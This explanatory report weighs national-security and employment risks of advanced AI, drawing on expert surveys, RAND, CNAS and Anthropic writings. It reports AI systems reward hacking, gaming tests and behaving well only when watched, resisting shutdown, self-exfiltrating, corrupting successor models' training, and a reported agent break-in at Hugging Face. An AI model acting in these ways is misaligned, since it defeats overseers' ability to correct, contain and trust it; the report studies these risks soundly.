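# National Security Risks and Job Disruption from Advanced AI, and How Experts Weigh Them Against the Benefits

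## The two warnings and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. Developers train the leading systems by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the system produces results that score well by some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Systems made in this way have improved quickly, and many researchers and company heads expect them to equal or surpass skilled people at most mental work. They give two main warnings about that prospect. The first, about national security, is that AI systems that do not reliably follow human intent could do grave harm to one country or to all of them. The second, about work, is that AI could displace workers faster than economies adjust. The same person often gives both warnings and also predicts great gains in science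 and medicine. But the two warnings involve different mechanisms, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other.

### Advanced AI and AI agents

Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across many kinds of mental work, including systems that developers expect but have not yet built. The term covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, as it does in Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. AGI has no agreed threshold. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind planned for a system that equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field.

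Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" more concretely in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Warnings differ in which of these levels they concern. Some of the gravest security warnings are about superintelligence, but people can lose their jobs to a system far below that level if it handles the few tasks that make up most of their work.

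An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. For example, an agent can book and pay for a flight that a chatbot could only suggest. Agents matter to both warnings because they can act directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. Employers can also give an agent a whole chain of tasks that used to need a person.

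### Alignment and misalignment

Suppose a company trains a customer-service program by rewarding it for every complaint it closes. The company wants its customers' problems solved, but promising a refund closes a complaint faster than investigating it does. The program therefore learns to promise refunds, including ones the company does not owe and will not pay. Training worked as designed, strengthening the behaviour that the reward measured, but the reward measured closed complaints instead of solved problems.

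Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and operators intend, and misalignment is a system's pursuit of something else. The refund program is misaligned through reward hacking, because it scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Goal misgeneralisation is a less obvious way to get a similar result. If the company had trained the program only on its own staff, who posed as customers and ended a conversation only once the program had solved their problem, the program might have learned the goal of getting customers to end the conversation. That goal and the intended one would always have coincided in training. But real customers also hang up because they are exhausted, so a program that wears them down would be meeting the goal it had learned.

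If the program misreads an order number and refunds the wrong person, this is a mistake rather than misalignment, because the program failed at the intended goal without pursuing another. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistaken if it does not know that harm will follow. They use "know" very broadly, to include biases learned in training, so a system can be misaligned without hiding anything or planning to deceive.

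Misalignment is also much less severe than loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down a system. The company can switch off its refund program as soon as it notices the problem.

### Four sources of security harm

AI could damage a country's security in at least four ways. People may misuse it by deliberately having it help them harm others, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power company. A misaligned system may do harm that no one asked for. A system may also cause an accident. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Finally, AI may shift power between states, so that one country can suddenly coerce another even though every system and operator has performed as planned.

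These four risks are worth separating because each calls for a different remedy. A developer can limit misuse by restricting access, monitoring use and guarding the model against theft. Misalignment calls for better training and oversight, plus controls that hold even if the training fails. Ordinary testing and safety engineering can do much to prevent accidents, so the DeepMind researchers judged severe harm from them much less likely. They counted shifts in power among the "structural" risks, which arise from the interaction of many parties and which no change to one person or system would have prevented. Structural risks mostly need new norms or institutions, and the researchers left them outside their plan. Even a careful developer's safety plan may therefore deal directly with only misuse and misalignment.

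Real cases can involve more than one source of risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers. Two of the remedies are also in tension, because a system that faithfully does what people want is more useful to someone who wants a weapon. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this tension. They accept that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and think that alignment methods could in principle avoid adding to misuse, but they argue that many current techniques plausibly do add to it, which would mean that an aligned system is not necessarily safe.

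### RAND's five problems

A list of five problems from RAND shows how much of the security worry depends on misalignment. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, testified to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) called the pace of progress uncertain and hotly debated, but thought AGI plausible enough, and its consequences large enough, for the government to plan for it. Mitre did not sort the five problems by cause. This report matches them with the four sources of harm as follows.

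| Problem | What could happen | Main source of harm | Does it need misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state suddenly gains a decisive capability, such as a first cyber strike that leaves its enemy unable to strike back in kind | Shift in power between states | No |
| Systemic shifts | Militaries that adopt AI well overtake those that adopt it badly, and the global balance moves | Shift in power between states | No |
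| Empowered nonexperts | AI explains to amateurs the specific steps towards dangerous weapons | Misuse | No |
| Artificial entities | An AI system acts independently across computer networks, beyond human control | Misalignment | Yes, for the harm described |
| Instability | States and companies race for the lead, misjudge one another and stumble into conflict | Shift in power, real or feared | No |

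Only the fourth requires misalignment. Mitre describes it as systems acting against the intentions of their designers or operators and, at the extreme, a loss of control in which a machine has reason to resist being turned off because it is pursuing an objective. The other four would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Wonder weapons arguably depend on obedience, because a government can hardly plan a first strike around a weapon that picks its own targets. In Mitre's opening scenario, a company announces the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. That would upset the balance between cyber attack and defence even if all of them followed orders.

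The list gives no probability or size for each problem, so this count doesn't show how much of the danger comes from the fourth. Someone who thinks loss of control could end in extinction will give that problem more weight than the other four combined. Misalignment could also worsen problems that can arise without it. A misaligned cyber weapon might start a conflict that no government ordered, and a race gives developers a reason to skip the tests that would have caught the misalignment.

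### Why jobs are a different kind of concern

Better alignment makes job loss more likely in the customer-service example. If the company repairs the reward, the program becomes well aligned: it solves complaints properly and never promises a refund that the company does not owe. It also becomes a good substitute for staff, which the faulty version was not, so the company can run its complaints desk with fewer people.

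Job disruption can therefore happen without misalignment. The system does what the employer intends, but the employer's interests conflict with the worker's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI risks written as a textbook chapter, places mass unemployment among the "systemic" risks, which do not require any single AI system to behave badly. Work on alignment will not remove this problem, and a country could experience severe job disruption without any security incident.

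Three terms recur in the dispute over jobs. The first, exposure, is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that researchers observe it doing. If an insurance clerk's job consists of ten tasks of equal length and AI could do six of them, the clerk's exposure is 60 per cent. If insurers use AI for only two, observed exposure is 20 per cent. The two figures can differ widely, so readers need to know which one a study reports.

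Displacement is a fall in demand for human labour because AI does the tasks instead, as when the insurer gives the six tasks to software and employs fewer clerks. Complementary use makes workers more productive without replacing their tasks. For example, the clerk still assesses each claim but has AI find the relevant clause in the policy. We can't predict from exposure alone which will follow. Complementary use can also reduce the number of jobs. If ten clerks each become 25 per cent more productive and the number of claims stays the same, eight can do the work. How many clerks the insurer needs then depends largely on whether cheaper service brings in more business.

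The two warnings overlap in one respect. Grey and Segerie note that mass unemployment could destabilise whole economies and cause social unrest and political upheaval, which would be a security problem. This threat comes from the political effects of job losses, so it would exist even if AI systems did exactly what they were told.

### How the warnings became prominent

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*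 (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The statement did not mention jobs or say what anyone should do to reduce the risk.

The Statement on Superintelligence was more demanding, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement, and Bloomberg Law reported it in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025). The institute's own account, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), listed Hinton and Bengio again, along with Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the political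 strategist Steve Bannon. It also listed economic displacement, national security risks and possible extinction together as concerns, so by then the two warnings were being made together. A later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories.

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which argued that powerful AI might be only one or two years away and described the dangers to prepare for. Amodei wrote that the concerns might prove moot. He favoured limited rules for the time being and said that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed then.

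On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). Coxon's allegation was narrower than the headlines suggested. He feared that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners later, but he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors during his four months there.

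Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. In the reply, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His figure is one expert's judgement and covers the ten years to 2036. Coxon had instead claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, or about 2030.

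Amodei's second essay of the year, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed on 12 September and called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons for the change since January: AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and the break-in at the AI firm Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. The essay named loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as separate risks, but the events that made it urgent all belonged to the security warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down. Within days, Altman had also acknowledged that AI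 could go "very badly".

Some people doubted the warnings. Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI and cybersecurity, said in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that the media hype about existential risk was out of proportion to the likelihood of that risk. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A commercial motive is harder to find for Coxon, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

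## What security practitioners and AI experts say in surveys

Amodei, Coxon and Hubinger have all worked at Anthropic, and people who speak out in public are seldom typical of their field. Surveys can reach people who have not spoken out. This section uses surveys of American security practitioners, specialists in AI risk, and a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters, as well as an older survey of AI researchers. Where the four surveys overlap, their results agree fairly well on which dangers come first but hardly at all on dates and probabilities. They cover security much more fully than jobs.

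### The security practitioners

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people who work or used to work on American national security. The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, including former under secretaries and retired generals. Just over half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. Only 16 per cent named cybersecurity, and 15 per cent named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

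The respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, made the top three for 72 per cent of them, followed by automated disinformation with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39 per cent. Ceding agency is a slow loss of control that could happen even if no system misbehaves, because officials might stop checking the systems' work. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top of a list, but order alone probably doesn't explain the 21-point lead for misuse by adversaries.

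Misuse came first, but respondents did not consider loss of control remote. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of them put it at 10 per cent or higher. Respondents were deeply split, however. The middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and the answers clustered towards both ends.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, misreports this result as 33 per cent of respondents expecting the scenario, when half of them gave it a probability of 33 per cent or more. The press release also describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". The full report's account of the question does not include that condition, so its wording would also cover a temporary loss of control.

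Respondents thought mass death much less likely. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 per cent put the probability at 10 per cent or more, but most put it below 5 per cent. A majority put the probability of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. These answers make sense only if the typical respondent expects most losses of control to kill far fewer than 10 million people.

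The survey sample probably contains too many people who already considered AI important, because the institute recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. All of the participants were based in the United States, so their answers don't represent the views of officials in London or Beijing. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. The researchers took sole responsibility for their conclusions, and nothing in the published method suggests that the funder changed the answers. But the partners had a view before the survey began. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), which announced the work, already asserted that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to govern it.

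The survey's timing probably pushed the results the other way. The last answers came in six days before OpenAI published its account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the results. The survey is best read as a record of opinion just before those events.

### Estimated risk and acceptable risk

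The survey also compared the risk that people expect with the risk they would accept. Each respondent chose a range for the probability of the catastrophe described above, such as 1 per cent to just under 5 per cent. Each also chose a range for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues checked which range was higher for each person.

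Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 45 per cent (25 people) put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 16 per cent (9 people) put it in the same range, and 39 per cent (22 people) put it in a lower one. The institute combined the first two groups and reported that 61 per cent placed the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable.

That figure may be too high, because it includes everyone who chose the same range for the risk they expect and the risk they would accept. Someone who expects a 2 per cent risk and would accept 4 per cent is counted, for example, even though their estimate is below their limit. The share whose estimate reached their limit is therefore between 45 and 61 per cent. The foreword also describes the result as the view of a majority of respondents, but the 34 people concerned make up 31 per cent of the whole sample. Many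 of the others could not name a limit. Of those who answered that question, 24 per cent said they were too uncertain.

Respondents' strict limits also contributed to this result as much as their gloomy forecasts did. The largest group, 35 per cent, would accept only a risk below 1 per cent, so even an estimate of 2 per cent would exceed their limit. Another 12 per cent, with similar careers, would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more. The question concerned the benefits of AI leadership, not cures for disease, which formal models of acceptable risk include.

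Respondents divided almost evenly between speed and safety, although people who think a risk exceeds their limit might be expected to call for a slowdown. While 38 per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29 per cent did the same for speed, a gap of about three people. Strong views mostly favoured safety, with 12 per cent strongly prioritising it and 2 per cent strongly prioritising speed.

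Respondents had much firmer views on particular uses and designs. Nearly all (96 per cent) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Only 10 per cent wanted to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, so a security official can evidently want fast progress in AI without wanting systems of that kind. Amodei's "powerful AI" closely fits this description.

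The same people saw large benefits. In open answers about what AI offers humanity, more than half named health, hoping for anything from individual cancer treatments to the eradication of diseases. About 30 respondents expected AI to speed up scientific discovery in general. For national security, they expected benefits mainly in cyber defence (78 per cent) and intelligence analysis (73 per cent). Practitioners expected both medical gains and catastrophic risk, but the researchers did not ask them to weigh one against the other.

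### The Delphi study of AI risk experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 risks on one scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered in three rounds between September and November 2025.

Experts rated the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts.

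The experts put the average chance of catastrophic harm without new safeguards at 21.5 per cent from dangerous AI capabilities, 21 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17 per cent from misalignment. With pragmatic safeguards, their estimates fell to 12 per cent for each of the first two and 9 per cent for misalignment. They therefore expected such safeguards to cut each risk by nearly half, but they did not say which safeguards they had in mind, and each may have imagined a different set.

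These figures look far more alarming than those of the security practitioners, but the threshold for catastrophe was much lower. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if it caused large enough losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. These figures can't be added together because one event could belong to several categories, and nobody estimated the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur.

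The order of the risks is more informative than their size. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8 per cent, matching the practitioners' emphasis on misuse. Concentration of power came next with 23.5 per cent. Tkeshelashvili is also a listed co-author of the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors served on its panel, so the two groups are not wholly separate. But most of the Delphi experts worked in universities and other research organisations, and only about 5 per cent worked in government, so the agreement extends beyond one professional group.

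### When advanced AI might arrive

Timing matters to both warnings because it determines how long governments and workers have to prepare. The practitioners' median guess for human-level AI was 2032. They expected superintelligence about five years later, though twenty said it would never arrive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that these dates are close to professional forecasters' estimates.

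One large panel of forecasters gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected from 20 April to 11 May, a period that partly overlapped with the practitioners' survey. The panel includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In a third, older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023.

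| Survey and group | What would have to exist | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, security practitioners | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
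| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The forecasting panel's definition is stricter than the practitioners', which explains some of the 18-year gap between their forecasts. But the table understates the gap in one respect, because the panel's experts gave only an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Their figures therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

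The panel's question was also odd because members had to predict whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which is partly a forecast about their colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier made an error in how it presented a question of this kind in *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel's early results. The institute corrected both the post and the underlying report after readers pointed it out.

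Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its experts also forecast how many hours of a human expert's work a software task could involve for AI to complete it with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This makes the panel's later dates harder to rely on, although an error about software tasks does not prove that 2050 is wrong for every desk job. The researchers' answers from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Their date for machines outperforming humans at every task was already 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

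### What the surveys found on jobs

None of these surveys produced a usable forecast of how many people will lose their jobs, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not ask for one. In open answers about benefits, more than a quarter of their respondents hoped for material abundance or relief from labour. One expected cheaper labour to bring "human leisure and freedom to think". Others linked the same change to a need for new skills and to an unresolved economic reordering, and one expected companies to deploy AI "as a tool for capitalism". Respondents disagreed, but their answers don't measure how many practitioners worry about displacement because the question was about opportunities.

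The Delphi study comes closest to putting the two warnings on one scale. With pragmatic safeguards in place, its experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, slightly more than the 9 per cent they gave misalignment. This does not necessarily mean that experts worry more about jobs than about misaligned AI.

The scale cannot support that conclusion. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would meet the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe if they were out of work for a year, even in a future that was going well overall. The category also covers inequality and worse working conditions, so 11 per cent is not the probability of mass unemployment. The two ratings also came from largely different people. Of the experts, 66 claimed knowledge of inequality and employment, and 125 claimed knowledge of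 misalignment.

The economic risk appeared hard to reduce. Saeri and colleagues attribute the risks that remained high despite safeguards largely to how markets are structured and how gains are distributed, which a developer's safety team cannot change.

The forecasting panel covered economic effects in a separate wave of questions. The panel's definition of AGI refers to occupations, but it allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Few employers would replace a clerk at that price, so large job losses might come well after AGI, even if the forecast date for AGI is correct. Displacement could also start well before AGI, since it does not require it.

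The older survey shows how much wording matters. The AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to automate every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that people picture something different when they think about whole jobs, and that a single survey question about automation deserves little trust.

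### Probabilities without precedents

Nobody can check a 33 per cent estimate of the chance of losing control of AI against past outcomes, because there is no series of similar cases to count. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a thousand days, by contrast, can check whether it rained on about 300 of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem with AI risk estimates and report that their experts disagreed more about risks that lack a historical record, such as misalignment, than about those with some precedent, such as cybercrime.

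Estimates also depend on who is asked. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, perhaps because they understand dangers that outsiders miss, or because people who already fear a technology may be more likely to specialise in its risks. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ran from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, though at least one of those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. The superforecasters' record does not settle who is right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes how the Forecasting Research Institute chose them, cites evidence that they stay accurate across several years of geopolitical questions, but the answers to those questions could be checked soon afterwards.

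Rankings within a survey are more reliable than the percentages, because a respondent who exaggerates every danger may still rank them sensibly. This is a reason to give the shared emphasis on misuse more weight than any single probability of catastrophe. The practitioners' answers about their own institutions are more reliable still, because they describe things the practitioners have seen at work. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 per cent named slow response and 48 per cent named legal and regulatory frameworks. Several also wrote that the government cannot test advanced AI systems independently and has to trust companies' claims about them.

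## The case that misaligned AI threatens national security

The security practitioners who ranked misuse first also took loss of control seriously. The danger from misuse needs little explaining. It is harder to see why a system that nobody turned against its owners should endanger their country, and people who expect this rely on an argument with several steps. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a leading version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Three researchers applied similar reasoning to defence and intelligence in CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. In outline, the argument runs:

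1. Training by reward gives a system an objective that its developers did not intend.
2. Their tests do not reveal it.
3. The system is so useful that its operators give it wide access and authority.
4. The system uses that access to pursue its own objective and does serious harm.
5. People cannot reverse the harm or regain control.

The worst outcomes require all five. A country could still suffer badly if only the first four came true.

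### How training instils the wrong objective

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using human judgements. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of a robot and picked the better one. A program used these choices to estimate what the person wanted, and the robot earned reward for doing it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which Amodei co-wrote, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This was reward hacking, because the robot earned reward for appearing to do the task without doing it. The researchers could fix the problem only because someone noticed it, and they did so by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

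Language models can do much the same by writing code that passes an automated check without doing the job. The CNAS researchers think the pressure to do this has grown since late 2024, because more of the progress in leading models now comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Earlier models learned mostly by predicting the next word of a text. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scores well, including exploiting loopholes the developers left open.

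Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

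Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour there must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like aimless action. An agent that fell into the first pit would meet only the first condition. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and its developers could not have known its preference without running that test.

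The coin problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a second team repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to teach the agent to find them anywhere. Varied training therefore helps a great deal, but in both cases the researchers knew which coincidence to break. Nobody can list all the coincidences in the training of a system that handles millions of different tasks.

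### Tests, and the effect of greater skill

A developer who tested the coin agent only on levels like those in training would have found nothing wrong, because a wrong objective does not show while it leads to the right behaviour. Testing is even harder if a system can recognise a test. The robot and the coin agent had no concept of deception, as the CNAS researchers point out, but language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about it. A model that could tell when people were testing it might behave well only then, and experiments have found signs of this.

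Greater skill reduces failures caused by unreliability but worsens those caused by misalignment. If a targeting system confuses lorries with missile launchers because its vision is poor, better vision will fix the problem. But if it learned to pick out camouflage nets because every launcher in its training pictures was under one, better vision will help it find more field hospitals under nets. The CNAS researchers add that a merely unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, whereas a misaligned one may keep pursuing the wrong objective and resist correction.

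The evidence does not show that more capable models always do more reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) tested AI agents on long programming jobs and measured reward hacking as the gap between their scores on tests they could see and their scores on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models did much better than weaker ones on the hidden tests, so the gap shrank as general ability rose, though it never reached zero. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from simple simulated environments that hid a safety score from the agent. Further training on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve the safety score, and sometimes lowered it.

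These findings are compatible. A more capable model seems to interpret its developers' intentions more accurately, while more training on a faulty measure makes a model better at scoring well on that measure. Both effects apply to advanced systems, and these results alone don't show which will dominate. The CNAS paper's narrower claim, that more capability *might* worsen a misaligned system, is still justified.

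### Why defence and intelligence are hard settings

Armed forces have long dealt with unreliable machines. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, killing 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. Engineers can find that kind of fault by checking the program's rules one by one. A trained AI system has no such rules to check, so its developers depend on testing it in conditions like those it will meet.

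War seldom offers such conditions. It produces situations that no training set contains, and a wrong objective is most likely to become apparent when circumstances change. An enemy will also search for the odd case in which a military program fails and create it on purpose, whereas a delivery company's routing program may never encounter such a case.

Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An intelligence agency needs a model that withholds information from users without clearance, helps deceive adversaries and supports the lawful use of force, but is still candid with its own commanders. Training a model to lie only in some contexts is harder than training it not to lie at all. The CNAS researchers compare these requirements to what governments ask of human operators, who must keep secrets and break ordinary rules when authorised without carrying the habit into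 the rest of their work.

All this makes it plausible that misalignment is more likely in military use, but nobody has measured it. The CNAS paper notes that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models more prone to misbehave, and recommends that the government fund such research.

The paper mentions the risk of a system trained for tactical success without regard for escalation. For example, an army might train a planning system on thousands of simulated border clashes. Its score rises when it wins and falls sharply if the war spreads, so the reward correctly penalizes escalation. But in every simulation the fastest victory is also the safest, because a short fight leaves no time for other forces to join in, so the system learns to win fast. Officers test it on new clashes from the same simulator, and it does better than their own staff.

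Then a real clash breaks out with a nuclear-armed neighbour. The fastest way to win is to destroy the radars that guide the neighbour's air defences, but those radars also warn of nuclear attack. A government that suddenly loses them may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. The recommendation is a mistake if the planner does not know what the radars are for, but the planner is misaligned if it knows and recommends the strike anyway because it learned to pursue speed. A more capable planner would destroy the radars sooner. A careful officer could still reject the plan, so the danger depends on how much authority the army has given the system by then.

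### The pressure to give systems more access

Organisations now limit what AI systems can access and do. An analysis system sees only some of an agency's data, a planning system cannot issue orders, and a cyber system works in an isolated environment under human supervision. Without these limits, the analysis system could connect reports from different agencies, the planner could send orders in time to matter, and the cyber system could operate on the open internet. The more capable these systems become, the more usefulness organisations give up by keeping the limits. The CNAS researchers therefore expect trust to replace skill as the main constraint on military AI, though the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 already treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

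Developers have a commercial reason to solve misalignment, since customers will pay more for a system they can trust with more responsibility. But they are also competing for market share, which makes it hard to justify moving scarce staff and computing power from the next product to a problem that may appear later. Outsiders also have trouble judging whether a company has done enough.

### Failures that people may be unable to reverse

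An army can withdraw a bad planning system. The CNAS researchers single out two failures that might leave people without that option.

In the first, called self-exfiltration, a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there on its own. Its developer can switch off the original but has little control over the copies. Whether a model could do this depends on its hacking skill, its internet connection and the strength of the defences around it. As recently as 2025, CNAS did not consider it a pressing concern, because models lacked the skill to escape reasonably secure systems. Their cyber abilities have since improved quickly. Agencies that deploy models for offensive hacking may face the problem first, because they choose models for the same skill that escape requires.

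The second is the corruption of AI research. Developers now use models to generate training data, write training code, shape rewards and evaluate new models. A person who did all this work would be a highly trusted insider, and a misaligned model in that position could produce data that passes on its own tendencies or overlook a fault in its successor. The flaw could then remain in newer models after the developer retired the original.

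Speed makes this harder to catch. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its model Claude wrote much of it. An engineer who doubled the time spent on review would have a quarter as long for each line. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity and overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read all the code.

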